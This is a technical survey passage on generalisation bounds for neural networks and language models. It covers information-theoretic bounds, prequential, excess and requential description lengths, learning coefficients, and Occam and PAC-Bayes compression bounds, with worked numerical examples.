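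Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, measure a substitute for the weights. They project the weights onto a random subspace with few dimensions, add noise, and compute the CMI of the result. The bound also includes a term for how much the substitution changes the gap. On the convex problems of Livni and of Attias and colleagues, one dimension is enough, and the gap is at most

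8LR/√n

where L is the steepest slope of the loss and R is the greatest allowed length of the weights. With L = R = 1 and 1,000 examples, this is 0.25. The bound shrinks as n grows, as it should. However, it holds for every training method, so it cannot explain why one generalises better than another. Livni had already noted that a standard Rademacher argument gives the same rate on that problem.

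Sefidgaran and colleagues also dispute that memorisation is necessary. For any training method, they construct a substitute model with nearly the same gap, from which no adversary can reliably identify a constant fraction of the training examples. This result is consistent with the theorem of Attias and colleagues, which applies only to weights of limited length, because the substitute's weights can be much longer.

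For a class of linear predictors that includes logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, Yueksel proved that losses do not reveal much less than weights do. If such a predictor is accurate on every distribution in a certain family and uses no more data than it needs, then on some of these distributions its loss differences reveal a constant fraction of the n coin flips. The proof requires at least about 32 times as many weights as examples, far fewer than Attias and colleagues needed. It does not cover neural networks or the substitute models of Sefidgaran and colleagues.

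In experiments with 50 to 3,000 examples, Yueksel estimated that the loss differences revealed about 0.9 bits per pair. For the method that averages its examples, the bound based on these differences stayed at about 2.1, or 128 to 6,290 times the true gap.

The bound fails because it multiplies the information by the largest possible loss difference, whereas typical differences are tiny. Using the root mean square difference instead gives a bound of the right order of magnitude. But the root mean square difference is already an upper limit on the gap without any information term, and in these experiments it exceeded the true gap by only 12% to 13%.

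## Measuring a trained network's description length from its training run

Any code for a network's weights gives an upper bound on I(W;S), which cannot be determined from a single trained network. Weights stored at finite precision come from a finite set, so I(W;S) is at most their entropy, which is at most the average length of any prefix-free code for them. Yang and colleagues use the same argument for an encoder φ to show that I(φ;S), the term that Kawaguchi and colleagues added to the information bottleneck bound, is at most the average description length of the network's weights.

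### Sending the model, then the data

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, including the description of the model itself.

Imagine a sender who has a set of inputs and their labels, and a receiver who has only the inputs. In a two-part code, the sender transmits the weights θ and then the labels, encoded with the network's predictions. The total length is

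L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)

where L(θ) is the number of bits that describe the weights. A more complex model is worth sending only if it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first.

In a classical statistical model, n examples determine each parameter only to a precision of about 1/√n, so the sender can round it to that precision and send it in about ½ log₂ n bits. Suppose a model with 20 parameters has a loss of 0.50 bits per label, and a model with 200 parameters has a loss of 0.49. The smaller model gives the shorter total description for 10,000 labels (about 5,100 bits, compared with 6,200), but the larger model gives the shorter one for a million labels (about 492,000 bits, compared with 500,200).

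For neural networks, simple two-part codes are far too long. A million 32-bit weights take 32 million bits, but the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 take only 166,000 bits with no model. Even at ½ log₂ n bits per weight, which is 7.8 bits for n = 50,000, the weights would take 47 times as many bits as the labels.

### Letting the receiver train the same network

The prequential (predictive sequential) code avoids this cost because the sender never transmits the weights. The sender and the receiver start with the same inputs, untrained network, training program and random seed. They then proceed as follows:

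1. The sender transmits the labels of a small first block with a uniform code, which takes log₂ k bits per label for k classes.
2. Both train their networks on all the labels sent so far. Everything else is identical, so they obtain identical weights.
3. The sender encodes the next block of labels with this network's predictions. The cost is the network's loss on examples that it has not yet trained on.
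4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label. Both then train on the full dataset, so the receiver also has the final network.

In the following example, 1,600 images each have one of four labels. All the losses are invented.

| Block | Labels in block | Labels already sent | Loss per label (invented) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 2.00 (uniform code) | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 1.50 | 150 |
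| 3 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 0.60 | 240 |
| 5 | 800 | 800 | 0.35 | 280 |

The prequential code length is 1,070 bits, compared with 3,200 for the uniform code. If the final network has a loss of 0.05 bits per label on the same 1,600 examples, or 80 bits in total, the prequential regret is 1,070 − 80 = 990 bits. This is the number of extra bits needed because coding starts without the final network, so it estimates that network's description length.

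*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this estimate as the area between the learning curve and the final loss. It uses blocks that grow exponentially, because the loss changes fastest when there are few examples. In the example above, the five training runs use 3,100 examples in total, about twice as many as the final run.

The estimate depends on what the two parties share. They share the initial weights, which therefore add nothing to the code length, so for a pretrained language model the code counts only what the model learns from the new labels. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) points out that the prequential code length is only an upper bound on the joint complexity of the data and the model, since a shorter program might produce both. The regret is the difference between two such upper bounds, so it can overestimate or underestimate the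 network's Kolmogorov complexity.

### The first comparison on deep networks

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares several codes for the training labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and reports the network's accuracy on test images for each code.

| Code | MNIST (bits) | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 (bits) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
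| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8.6 million | 98.4% | over 428 million | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400,000 | 98.4% | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9,280 | 90% | over 92,800 | 70% |
| Variational | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures are lower limits because they count only the bits for the weights, not the bits needed to encode the labels using the network. The random-subspace version restricts training to a low-dimensional subspace of the weights, as in the slicing method of Nadjahi and colleagues. On MNIST, 290 numbers of 32 bits each were enough for 90% accuracy.

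The variational code describes each weight only as precisely as necessary. The sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution α over the weights. The sender then chooses a second distribution β, and the code length is D(β‖α) plus the average code length of the labels when the weights are drawn from β. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions can have a distribution close to the prior, which takes few bits to encode. The paper is inconsistent about the variational results. Elsewhere it gives 24,100 bits and 95.5% accuracy for MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy for CIFAR-10.

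The prequential code was half as long as the variational code on CIFAR-10 and less than a fifth as long on MNIST. Blier and Ollivier did not expect this, because variational training directly minimises the variational code length. They suggested that the optimisation may have been imperfect, or that independent Gaussians describe the weights poorly, but left the question open. Their results showed that a network with many parameters can still compress its training labels, even when the code accounts for the network.

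Blier and Ollivier use a counting argument to show that random labels are essentially incompressible. For any programming language chosen in advance, the chance that some program describes uniformly random labels with a saving of more than 21 bits is less than one in a million.

The prequential code suffers from the catch-up problem. A large network trained on few examples may make confident mistakes, and encoding the labels it gets wrong then takes more bits than a uniform code would. The best CIFAR-10 network needed about 1,000 examples before its predictions beat the uniform code, and 5,000 before its total code length did. Blier and Ollivier reduced the total from 45,300 to 34,600 bits by letting the sender choose the best of four models for each block. The final network's accuracy was the same, so about 10,700 bits of the original code length came from poor early predictions rather than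 information in the final weights.

### Surplus and excess description length

The regret subtracts the final network's code length for its own training labels, which memorisation can reduce to zero. Two related measures subtract a loss on new data instead. Surplus description length, which Whitney and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the lowest expected loss that any setting of the weights can reach. This is usually unknown. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace it with the final network's test loss:

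excess description length = prequential code length − n × test loss

For the 1,600 images above, suppose that the lowest possible loss is 0.15 bits per label and the final network's test loss is 0.25.

| Measure | Loss subtracted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | Final network on the training labels, 0.05 | 990 bits |
| Surplus description length | Best possible on new data, 0.15 | 830 bits |
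| Excess description length | Final network on new data, 0.25 | 670 bits |

The regret exceeds the excess description length by n times the generalisation gap, which here is 1,600 × 0.20 = 320 bits. Regret therefore includes everything that helps the network reproduce its training labels, including memorisation, whereas excess description length counts only what also improves predictions on new data.

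Donoway and colleagues designed the measure for fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model. They add up the losses on each batch, measured just before the model first trains on it. Training logs already contain these losses, so the measure doesn't require separate runs on smaller datasets. The model may then train on the same data many more times without adding to the description length, because the receiver can repeat those passes.

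**Random labels.** If labels are independent of the inputs, no model can predict new ones better than chance. With ten classes, the first-pass loss and the test loss are each at least 3.32 bits per label on average. Donoway and colleagues conclude that the expected excess is zero. This holds only if training does not make predictions on new data worse. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels might give one class a probability of 91% on each new image and the other nine 1% each. Its test loss would be 5.99 bits per label, and if the first-pass loss were 3.32 bits per label, the excess would be about −134,000 bits.

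**Negative values.** Each label is new to the model when the sender encodes it, so its expected code length is the model's current loss on new data. The expected excess is therefore n times the difference between the average loss on new data during the first pass and the final model's loss on new data. It is negative when the final model's loss is higher, which can happen if the learning rate is too large or training continues after overfitting begins. Donoway and colleagues proved that the expected excess cannot be negative if no update increases the expected loss on new data, though a single measurement can still fall slightly below zero by chance.

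A single informative example can produce a large improvement with only a small excess. Suppose a pretrained model could follow any of 1,024 equally likely rules, and each rule gives a different answer to a certain question. Encoding the correct answer takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and that answer identifies the rule. If the rules also all give different answers to every later question, this one example saves 10 bits on each of those questions.

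A yes-or-no label cannot do this reliably. Suppose one of the 1,024 rules answers "yes" and the rest answer "no". A "yes" still takes 10 bits to encode and identifies the rule, but its probability is 1 in 1,024, so the label provides only 0.011 bits on average. The average information from a label cannot exceed the label's entropy. Donoway and colleagues state that a label can provide log m bits about m rules whatever its entropy, which is true of a rare label but not of the average over all labels.

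### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can elicit an ability that a pretrained model already has but does not show, or teach it a new one. The two cases may have the same accuracy before training and the same accuracy after it. Donoway and colleagues consider the difference important for safety because people with few resources may be able to elicit a hidden ability.

Their model of teaching is a task with K separate facts. One example is enough to learn a fact, and knowing it saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. After n examples the expected excess is about

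KΔ [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 100 facts that save 3 bits each, the formula gives:

| Examples | Excess (bits) | Excess per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 179 | 160 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 |

After 10 examples, the model has not yet learned most of the facts, so its loss on new data is almost as high as its average loss during training. The excess per example rises as the model learns more of the facts, then falls once further examples mostly repeat them. When training only elicits an ability, Donoway and colleagues expect the excess per example to fall from the start, and the total excess to be small relative to the improvement.

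The shape of the curve alone is not conclusive. If a model learns a new skill gradually, with a loss that falls as a power of the number of examples, the excess per example also falls from the start. The format of the answers can distort the curve too, because a model quickly learns to begin with words like "The answer is". Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself.

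They report the expected patterns in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Teaching a model multiplication first changed a later task from teaching to eliciting and reduced the information that task needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, found that a few bits in a single example were often enough to elicit a large share of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of a performance gap.

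Small adapters began to perform worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of excess per trainable parameter for elicited abilities, and at more than 1 bit for taught ones. The threshold for taught abilities is closer to the 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues' adapters could store. Donoway and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for either threshold.

### What the regret says about the weights

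A prequential code encodes only labels, so it is unclear which description of the weights the regret measures. Blier and Ollivier informally interpreted the regret as the information the weights contain about the data, and Yang and colleagues formalised this idea as a theorem.

Keep the training inputs X fixed, draw labels Y for them from their true distribution P, and train a network. Repeating this with new labels gives a distribution T of trained weights θ. If training is deterministic and a condition on the final network holds, then

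expected regret ≥ H(θ|X) + E[D(P‖Q)]

where Q is the distribution over labels that the prequential code implies. H(θ|X) is the average length of the best code for weights that follow T. The divergence cannot be negative, so the expected regret is at least this description length. If training is random, I(θ;Y|X), the information that the weights hold about the labels beyond what the inputs give, replaces H(θ|X).

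The condition is

p_θ(Y|X) ≥ T(Y|X,θ)

The condition compares the network with a hypothetical observer who sees the inputs and final weights and knows the training method and the true distribution of labels. From these, the observer works out the probability of each possible set of training labels. The condition holds if the network gives the actual training labels at least as high a probability as the observer does.

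The condition holds if the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many different sets of labels would have led to the same weights, which leaves the observer unsure. It fails if the network underfits, because the left-hand side is then small. It can also fail if the network memorises so much that the observer can infer the labels from the weights, because the right-hand side is then close to 1. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, regret tracked the generalisation gap closely overall, but three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, which is impossible for a description length.

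Nobody can check the condition directly for a deep network. Doing so would require knowing which sets of labels lead to exactly the same weights, and 50,000 images in ten classes can be labelled in 10^50,000 ways.

Yang and colleagues consider it typical for many sets of labels to lead to the same weights. This is doubtful for 32-bit weights, because changing one label alters the gradients and so almost always changes at least the last digits of some weights. The observer could then identify the labels with certainty, and the condition would require a training loss of exactly zero. However, their proof implies that violating the condition matters little when the training loss is small. The observer's probability cannot exceed 1, so the inequality can be off by at most the final network's code length for the training labels. If the figures for the 1,600 images were averages, this would raise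 the limit on the description length from 990 to 1,070 bits.

A more important limitation is that nobody could build the code for the weights, because T depends on the true distribution of the labels. If the inputs determine the labels completely, deterministic training can produce only one set of weights from those inputs. The description length H(θ|X) is then zero, even if the regret is thousands of bits. The theorem therefore does not show that the weights would fit in a file as short as the regret.

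### Replacing half the parameter count

The classical figure of ½ log₂ n bits per parameter is based on the assumption that different parameter settings always give different functions. In a neural network, different settings can give the same function, so networks can have much shorter descriptions. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces d/2, half the number of parameters, with a number called the learning coefficient, λ.

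The learning coefficient describes how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the permitted excess loss ε shrinks. Consider two models with two weights, a and b:

- If the excess loss is a² + b², the good settings form a disc with area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so specifying a point in the disc takes one more bit. Here λ = 1, which is d/2.
- If the excess loss is a², then b has no effect, and the good settings form a strip of width 2√ε. Halving ε takes only half a bit more, so λ = ½.

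In general, the volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), where the whole number m is called the multiplicity. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use this to construct a two-part code. Functions that occupy a larger volume of weight settings get shorter codewords, and ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Compared with a code based on the true distribution, the extra length is

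λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly.

For a million parameters and n = 50,000 examples, the classical formula gives 7.8 million bits. If the learning coefficient λ were 1,000, the leading term would be 15,600 bits. In Bayesian learning, λ/n is also the leading term of the generalisation error.

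#### Estimating it

For large networks, researchers estimate a local version of λ around the trained weights w*:

1. Start at w* and take many small steps that follow the gradient of the loss, with random noise added to each step. A penalty on distance keeps the weights near w*.
2. Average the loss over the weights visited and subtract the loss at w*.
3. Multiply the result by nβ, a setting that determines how strongly the loss constrains the random walk.

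If nβ is 30 and the average loss is 2 above the loss at w*, the estimate is 30 × 2 = 60. The estimate is low when many directions have no effect on the loss, because the weights can then move without increasing it much. One estimate for a model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 3.5 hours on a single H200 GPU.

#### Comparing it with compressibility

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether models with a higher estimated coefficient are harder to compress. They used training checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced levels and found the smallest number of levels that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. For each model, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient over a selected range of checkpoints, with an R² of at least 0.98.

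This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Both quantities increase during training, and plotting the number of levels against the training step gives a similar curve. The reported fits also leave out some checkpoints, and they use the number of levels, whereas the theory predicts a straight line for its logarithm, the number of bits per weight.

Results for other kinds of compression were mixed. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher coefficients were mostly harder to compress, but the trend levelled off late in training for the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected pattern, but adding noise of a fixed size gave no clear pattern. Removing attention heads produced curves too irregular to compare.

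The estimates are also implausibly small, in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. In theory, the number of bits needed per weight is approximately (λ/d) log₂(1/ε), which is less than a millionth of a bit for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and ε = 0.5, although rounding each weight separately takes at least one bit. Urdshals and colleagues accept that their estimates probably differ from the true values. The method is accurate for deep linear networks, where the true coefficient is known, but there is no such check for large transformers. The estimates also change with β, and the value that theory recommends makes the random walk unstable. Urdshals and colleagues therefore focus on comparing checkpoints of the same model with the same settings.

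## Turning a short description into a guarantee on error

A short proof gives a guarantee called an Occam bound, named after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The bound is an upper limit on a network's error on new data, calculated from its training error, the number of training examples and the length of a code that describes the network.

### The Occam bound

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and someone chooses a prefix-free code for networks before seeing the training data. Let L(h) be the length in bits of the codeword for network h. The proof has three steps:

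1. **Hoeffding's inequality.** For a single network fixed in advance, the probability that its expected loss exceeds its average loss on n training examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).
2. **A failure budget for each network.** Training chooses the network after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every network in the code at once. Let δ be the total failure probability we accept, and allow network h a share of δ2^(−L(h)). Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to this share and solving for ε gives the margin for that network.
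3. **Union bound and Kraft's inequality.** The probability that at least one guarantee fails is at most the sum of the shares, δ Σ 2^(−L(h)). By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−L(h)) over all codewords is at most 1, so the total is at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the code therefore satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

A network with a short codeword gets a large share of the allowed failure probability, so the bound adds only a small margin to its training error. The formula resembles Xu and Raginsky's bound, with the code length in place of I(W;S), but it holds for a single training run, while theirs limits only the average over many runs.

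With 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the margins are:

| Description of the network | Bits | Added to the training error |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (fixed in advance) | 0 | 0.005 |
| Short code | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Longer code | 10,000 | 0.24 |
| Long code | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| One million raw 32-bit weights | 32 million | 13.6 |

The last margin is vacuous, and so is the bound for any description longer than about 173,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per training example.

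The code can use anything that does not depend on the training data, including the architecture and the random initial weights. It cannot be tailored to the trained network, because then anyone could assign their own network a one-bit codeword. For the same reason, an experimenter who tries 1,024 compression settings and keeps the best has to add 10 bits to the description to identify it.

### From one network to a distribution

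PAC-Bayes bounds extend this argument from a single network to a probability distribution over networks. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, trace them to work by John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester in the late 1990s. The experimenter fixes a prior distribution P over the weights before seeing the data and chooses a posterior distribution Q afterwards, usually one concentrated around the trained weights. The bound holds for every Q at once, so the posterior does not have to come from Bayes' rule, despite its name.

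In McAllester's version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average expected loss ≤ average training loss + √((D(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

Both averages are over networks drawn from Q, and the KL divergence D(Q‖P) is in nats. If Q always produces the same network h, and P gives h a probability of 2^(−L(h)), the divergence is L(h) ln 2. The bound then matches the Occam bound, apart from small terms.

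The divergence is also a code length when Q is spread out, as in the variational code. Using a code built for P to describe one particular network drawn from Q takes more than D(Q‖P) bits. But if any network from Q is acceptable, the sender can use the choice among them to encode part of another message. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) explains that the sender recovers H(Q) bits this way, so the net code length is exactly D(Q‖P).

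For example, suppose the prior for a weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training sets the weight to 0.5. If the network works only when the weight is accurate to about 0.01, a posterior of that width has a KL divergence of 6.1 bits from the prior. If an accuracy of 0.1 is enough, the divergence falls to 2.8 bits.

The guarantee then covers a stochastic network, which draws new weights from Q for every prediction.

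### Informative bounds for image classifiers

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks with many more parameters than training examples. Dziugaite and Roy first trained networks in the ordinary way to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST images. They then gave each weight its own Gaussian noise and adjusted the weights and noise levels by gradient descent to minimise the bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights, which do not depend on the data.

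For networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds on error were between 16% and 22%, while the stochastic networks' test error was about 3%. In the best case, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits for 471,000 parameters. McAllester's formula would give a bound of about 24% for this divergence. Dziugaite and Roy obtained 16% from a version in which, when the training error is close to zero, the margin is roughly proportional to D(Q‖P)/n rather than to its square root. With random labels, the divergence was 39 times as large and the bound was 135%.

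Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, called this method creative but said it gave little insight into which network properties are favourable. They proposed noise stability, a measurable property. In a trained image classifier, noise added to one layer's input fades as it passes through later layers, so a rough copy of the layer is good enough. To make the copy, they generated random matrices of +1s and −1s before seeing the data, recorded how closely the layer's weights matched each one, and rebuilt the layer from those numbers.

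If the compressed network has q numbers with r possible values each, and n is the number of training examples, its error on new data is at most the original network's margin loss plus a term of order √(q log r / n). The margin loss is the share of training examples on which the correct class does not beat the others by a chosen margin. Arora and colleagues calculated about 22,700 effective parameters for one layer with 2.36 million weights, but 3.5 million for another with 590,000 weights. They ignored constants, logarithms and the dependence on depth, so these figures do not give a guaranteed error rate. Even without those factors, 3.5 million parameters in a single layer are too many for an informative bound from 50,000 images.

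Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used standard compression tools instead. They took a network with 431,000 parameters that sorts MNIST images into ten digits, removed all but 1.5% of its weights and rounded the rest to 16 values. The compressed network took up 8.1 kilobytes. Because it also tolerated noise in its weights, its effective size was 6.2 kilobytes, or about 51,000 bits. This gave an error bound of 46%.

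On ImageNet, their network had an effective size of 350 kilobytes and an error of 35% on the training images. The bound on its error on new images was 96.5%, slightly below the 99.9% error of random guessing among 1,000 classes. This was the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet.

Lotfi and colleagues made the network compressible by training it in a random subspace of the weights, as Nadjahi and colleagues later did, and by learning the rounding levels along with the weights. They then used an arithmetic code, which takes fewer bits for more common levels. They included the size of the subspace and the number of levels in the description, so they could choose the best values for each dataset. Their best MNIST network took up only 0.38 kilobytes.

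| Dataset | Zhou and colleagues' method | Lotfi and colleagues, random start | Lotfi and colleagues, pretrained start | Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on part of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 91.6% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

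All the figures are upper limits on error. For the pretrained networks, the code describes only how the weights changed after pretraining, which used a different dataset. The bound therefore covers what the network learned from the new data, but does not explain why pretraining worked.

The bounds in the last column are the lowest, but they explain the least about generalisation. To get them, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on part of the dataset, used it to define the prior, and computed the bound on the remaining examples. The best bounds came from leaving that network almost unchanged, so that D(Q‖P) was close to zero. The calculation then amounts to testing a finished network on held-out data. Such a test gives a much better guarantee than any compression bound. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured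 error, with 95% confidence. Researchers compute the other bounds to find out whether a short description is enough to account for generalisation.

### Language models: from documents to tokens

One problem with language models is that their loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Researchers solve this with prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's predictions with a small share α of a uniform guess. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the loss then cannot exceed ln(V/α).

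The other problem is that the Occam bound requires independent examples, and the tokens in a text are not independent. Lotfi and co-authors published the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in 2024, treating whole documents as the examples. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues point out that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. An informative bound therefore required compressing the model more than 100-fold, which severely degraded its performance.

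Later bounds by Lotfi and co-authors count tokens instead. They limit the model's expected loss averaged over all positions in the training text, where the next token at each position is redrawn from the true distribution and the preceding text stays fixed. The bounds therefore cover new continuations of the training text but do not directly guarantee performance on new documents.

Finzi and colleagues tightened this approach. Their bound for a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens and rounded to b bits per parameter, is

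expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

where C is about (N/D) b ln 2, the size of the compressed model in nats per training token. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, √(2C) is the cost of smoothing, and the quantisation gap is the increase in training loss caused by rounding. The expected loss is that of the rounded and smoothed model, whereas the training loss is that of the original. The earlier token-level bound had a leading term proportional to √C, which is larger than C when C is small.

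Finzi and colleagues give an example with 50,000 possible tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter. Models trained with this many tokens per parameter are called compute-optimal because the ratio makes about the best use of a fixed amount of computation. C is about 1/9, and the terms after the training loss add up to about 1.8 nats per token. With a typical training loss of 2 nats, the guarantee is 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for a uniform guess.

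They evaluated the bound on Pythia models trained on close to 20 tokens per parameter and rounded to 4 bits per parameter. Larger models had better bounds because the training loss, the variation in loss and the quantisation gap all fell. But with b and N/D fixed, C is the same for a model of any size, so the two largest additions, C ln V and √(2C), did not shrink.

To reduce them, the code's length has to grow more slowly than the number of parameters, N. Finzi and colleagues estimated that the information in the models, measured by prequential regret, grew roughly with the square root of N. The regret only estimates this information and doesn't provide a code that can reproduce the model, so it cannot support a rigorous guarantee. It was also larger than the 4-bit description for all the Pythia models they tested.

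### Requential coding

In July 2026, *Requential Coding* introduced a valid code that does grow more slowly. A prequential code uses many of its bits to reproduce the exact training data, including the parts that no model could predict. The new code avoids this because the model being described, called the student, can learn from any text with suitable statistics.

As in prequential coding, the sender and receiver start with the same untrained student, training program and random seed. The sender also has a teacher, a model that is usually training on real data at the same time. They then repeat these steps:

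1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text. Both parties have the same student and seed, so they can produce the same list.
2. The sender chooses a candidate by a random rule that makes the chosen batch equivalent to a sample from the teacher, and sends its number.
3. The receiver generates the candidate with that number. Both parties train their copies of the student on it, so the copies stay identical.

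At the end, the receiver has the trained student but has never seen the teacher or the real data.

If P is the student's distribution over batches and Q is the teacher's, each number takes about D(Q‖P) bits. Roughly, a batch that is 1,000 times more likely under Q than under P appears about once in 1,000 candidates, so its number takes about 10 bits. If P and Q are the same, the first candidate can be used, however unpredictable the text is.

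Suppose the next token is "yes" or "no", and the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 90% while the student gives it 80%. Encoding one particular token from the teacher with the student's predictions takes 0.52 bits on average, while the divergence between their predictions is only 0.05 bits. Each message also has an overhead of at least a few bits, which is negligible when the message covers a batch of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

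Finding a suitable candidate would take about 2^D(Q‖P) attempts per batch, which is usually impossible. But a guarantee requires only that the code exists, so nobody has to send the message. The experimenters therefore sampled batches directly from the teacher, trained the student on them and added up the divergences. If the teacher has to be trained too, this takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

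For models with 100 million parameters, the code length per token was 10 to 100 times shorter than with prequential coding. Averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps shortened the code further. So did occasionally resetting the teacher to the student and retraining it to its previous loss, which left it closer to the student.

#### Bounds for models with up to a billion parameters

The code length can replace the 4-bit description in Finzi and colleagues' bound. *Requential Coding* compares the two versions of the bound on models with up to a billion parameters, trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text, with 20 tokens per parameter. Its 4-bit baseline is idealised: it assumes that rounding does no harm to the model. The requential bounds were better than the 4-bit ones and improved with scale.

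The code took up about 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, C ln V and √(2C) together add about 0.6 nats per token, compared with 2.0 nats at 4 bits. Excluding the smallest models, the number of bits per parameter also fell as a power of model size. If that trend continues, the guaranteed gap will shrink towards zero as models grow. The gap cannot approach zero at 4 bits per parameter, because C stays at 0.14.

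The difference is greater when the amount of data is fixed. With 2 billion training tokens, describing a billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter gives C = 1.4, and C ln V alone is 15 nats, so the bound is vacuous. For models that predict text one character at a time, the requential bound instead fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. A uniform guess among the 96 characters has a loss of 4.56 nats.

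Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. The same was true of ensembles, which average the predictions of up to eight models. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but the bound was best after about one pass, then worsened because the code grew faster than the loss fell.

#### What each guarantee covers

| Bound | Network covered | Quantity limited | Unit of data |
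|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Adjusted network with noisy weights | Error | Image |
| Arora and colleagues | Network rebuilt from random projections | Error, with factors omitted | Image |
| Zhou and colleagues | Pruned and rounded network, with noisy weights | Error | Image |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Rounded network trained in a subspace | Error | Image |
| First language-model bounds | Heavily compressed and smoothed model | Loss | Document |
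| Finzi and colleagues | Rounded and smoothed model | Loss | Token |
| *Requential Coding* | Smoothed student | Loss | Token |

None of these guarantees covers the original network after ordinary training. Arora and colleagues noted that their guarantee would cover it if the compressed network behaved like the original on all inputs, not just the training examples. In *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021), Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues proved a version of Arora and colleagues' bounds for the original network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) also addresses unmodified trained networks.

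### Does a tight bound explain anything?

*Position* (2025) argues that many measures of generalisation are fragile and that a numerically tight bound need not identify the cause of generalisation. It makes two criticisms of Lotfi and colleagues' bounds. First, modern networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, whereas the compressed substitutes can have a large training error, so a bound that relies on a substitute may reflect the quality of the compression method more than the reason the original network generalises. Second, the paper found that the KL divergence hardly changed with the size of the training set, although a good measure should reflect how more data changes the learning problem.

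The criticism about substitutes is the stronger of the two. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds favour models with fewer parameters, although larger ones tend to generalise better. *Requential Coding* found the opposite ordering with a better code, so the earlier preference for small models came at least partly from the compression method. A constant divergence is less clearly a fault. If a network has already learned a rule, further examples of it need not lengthen the network's description. But the bound then improves only because n is larger, and it does not show what the extra data changed in the network.

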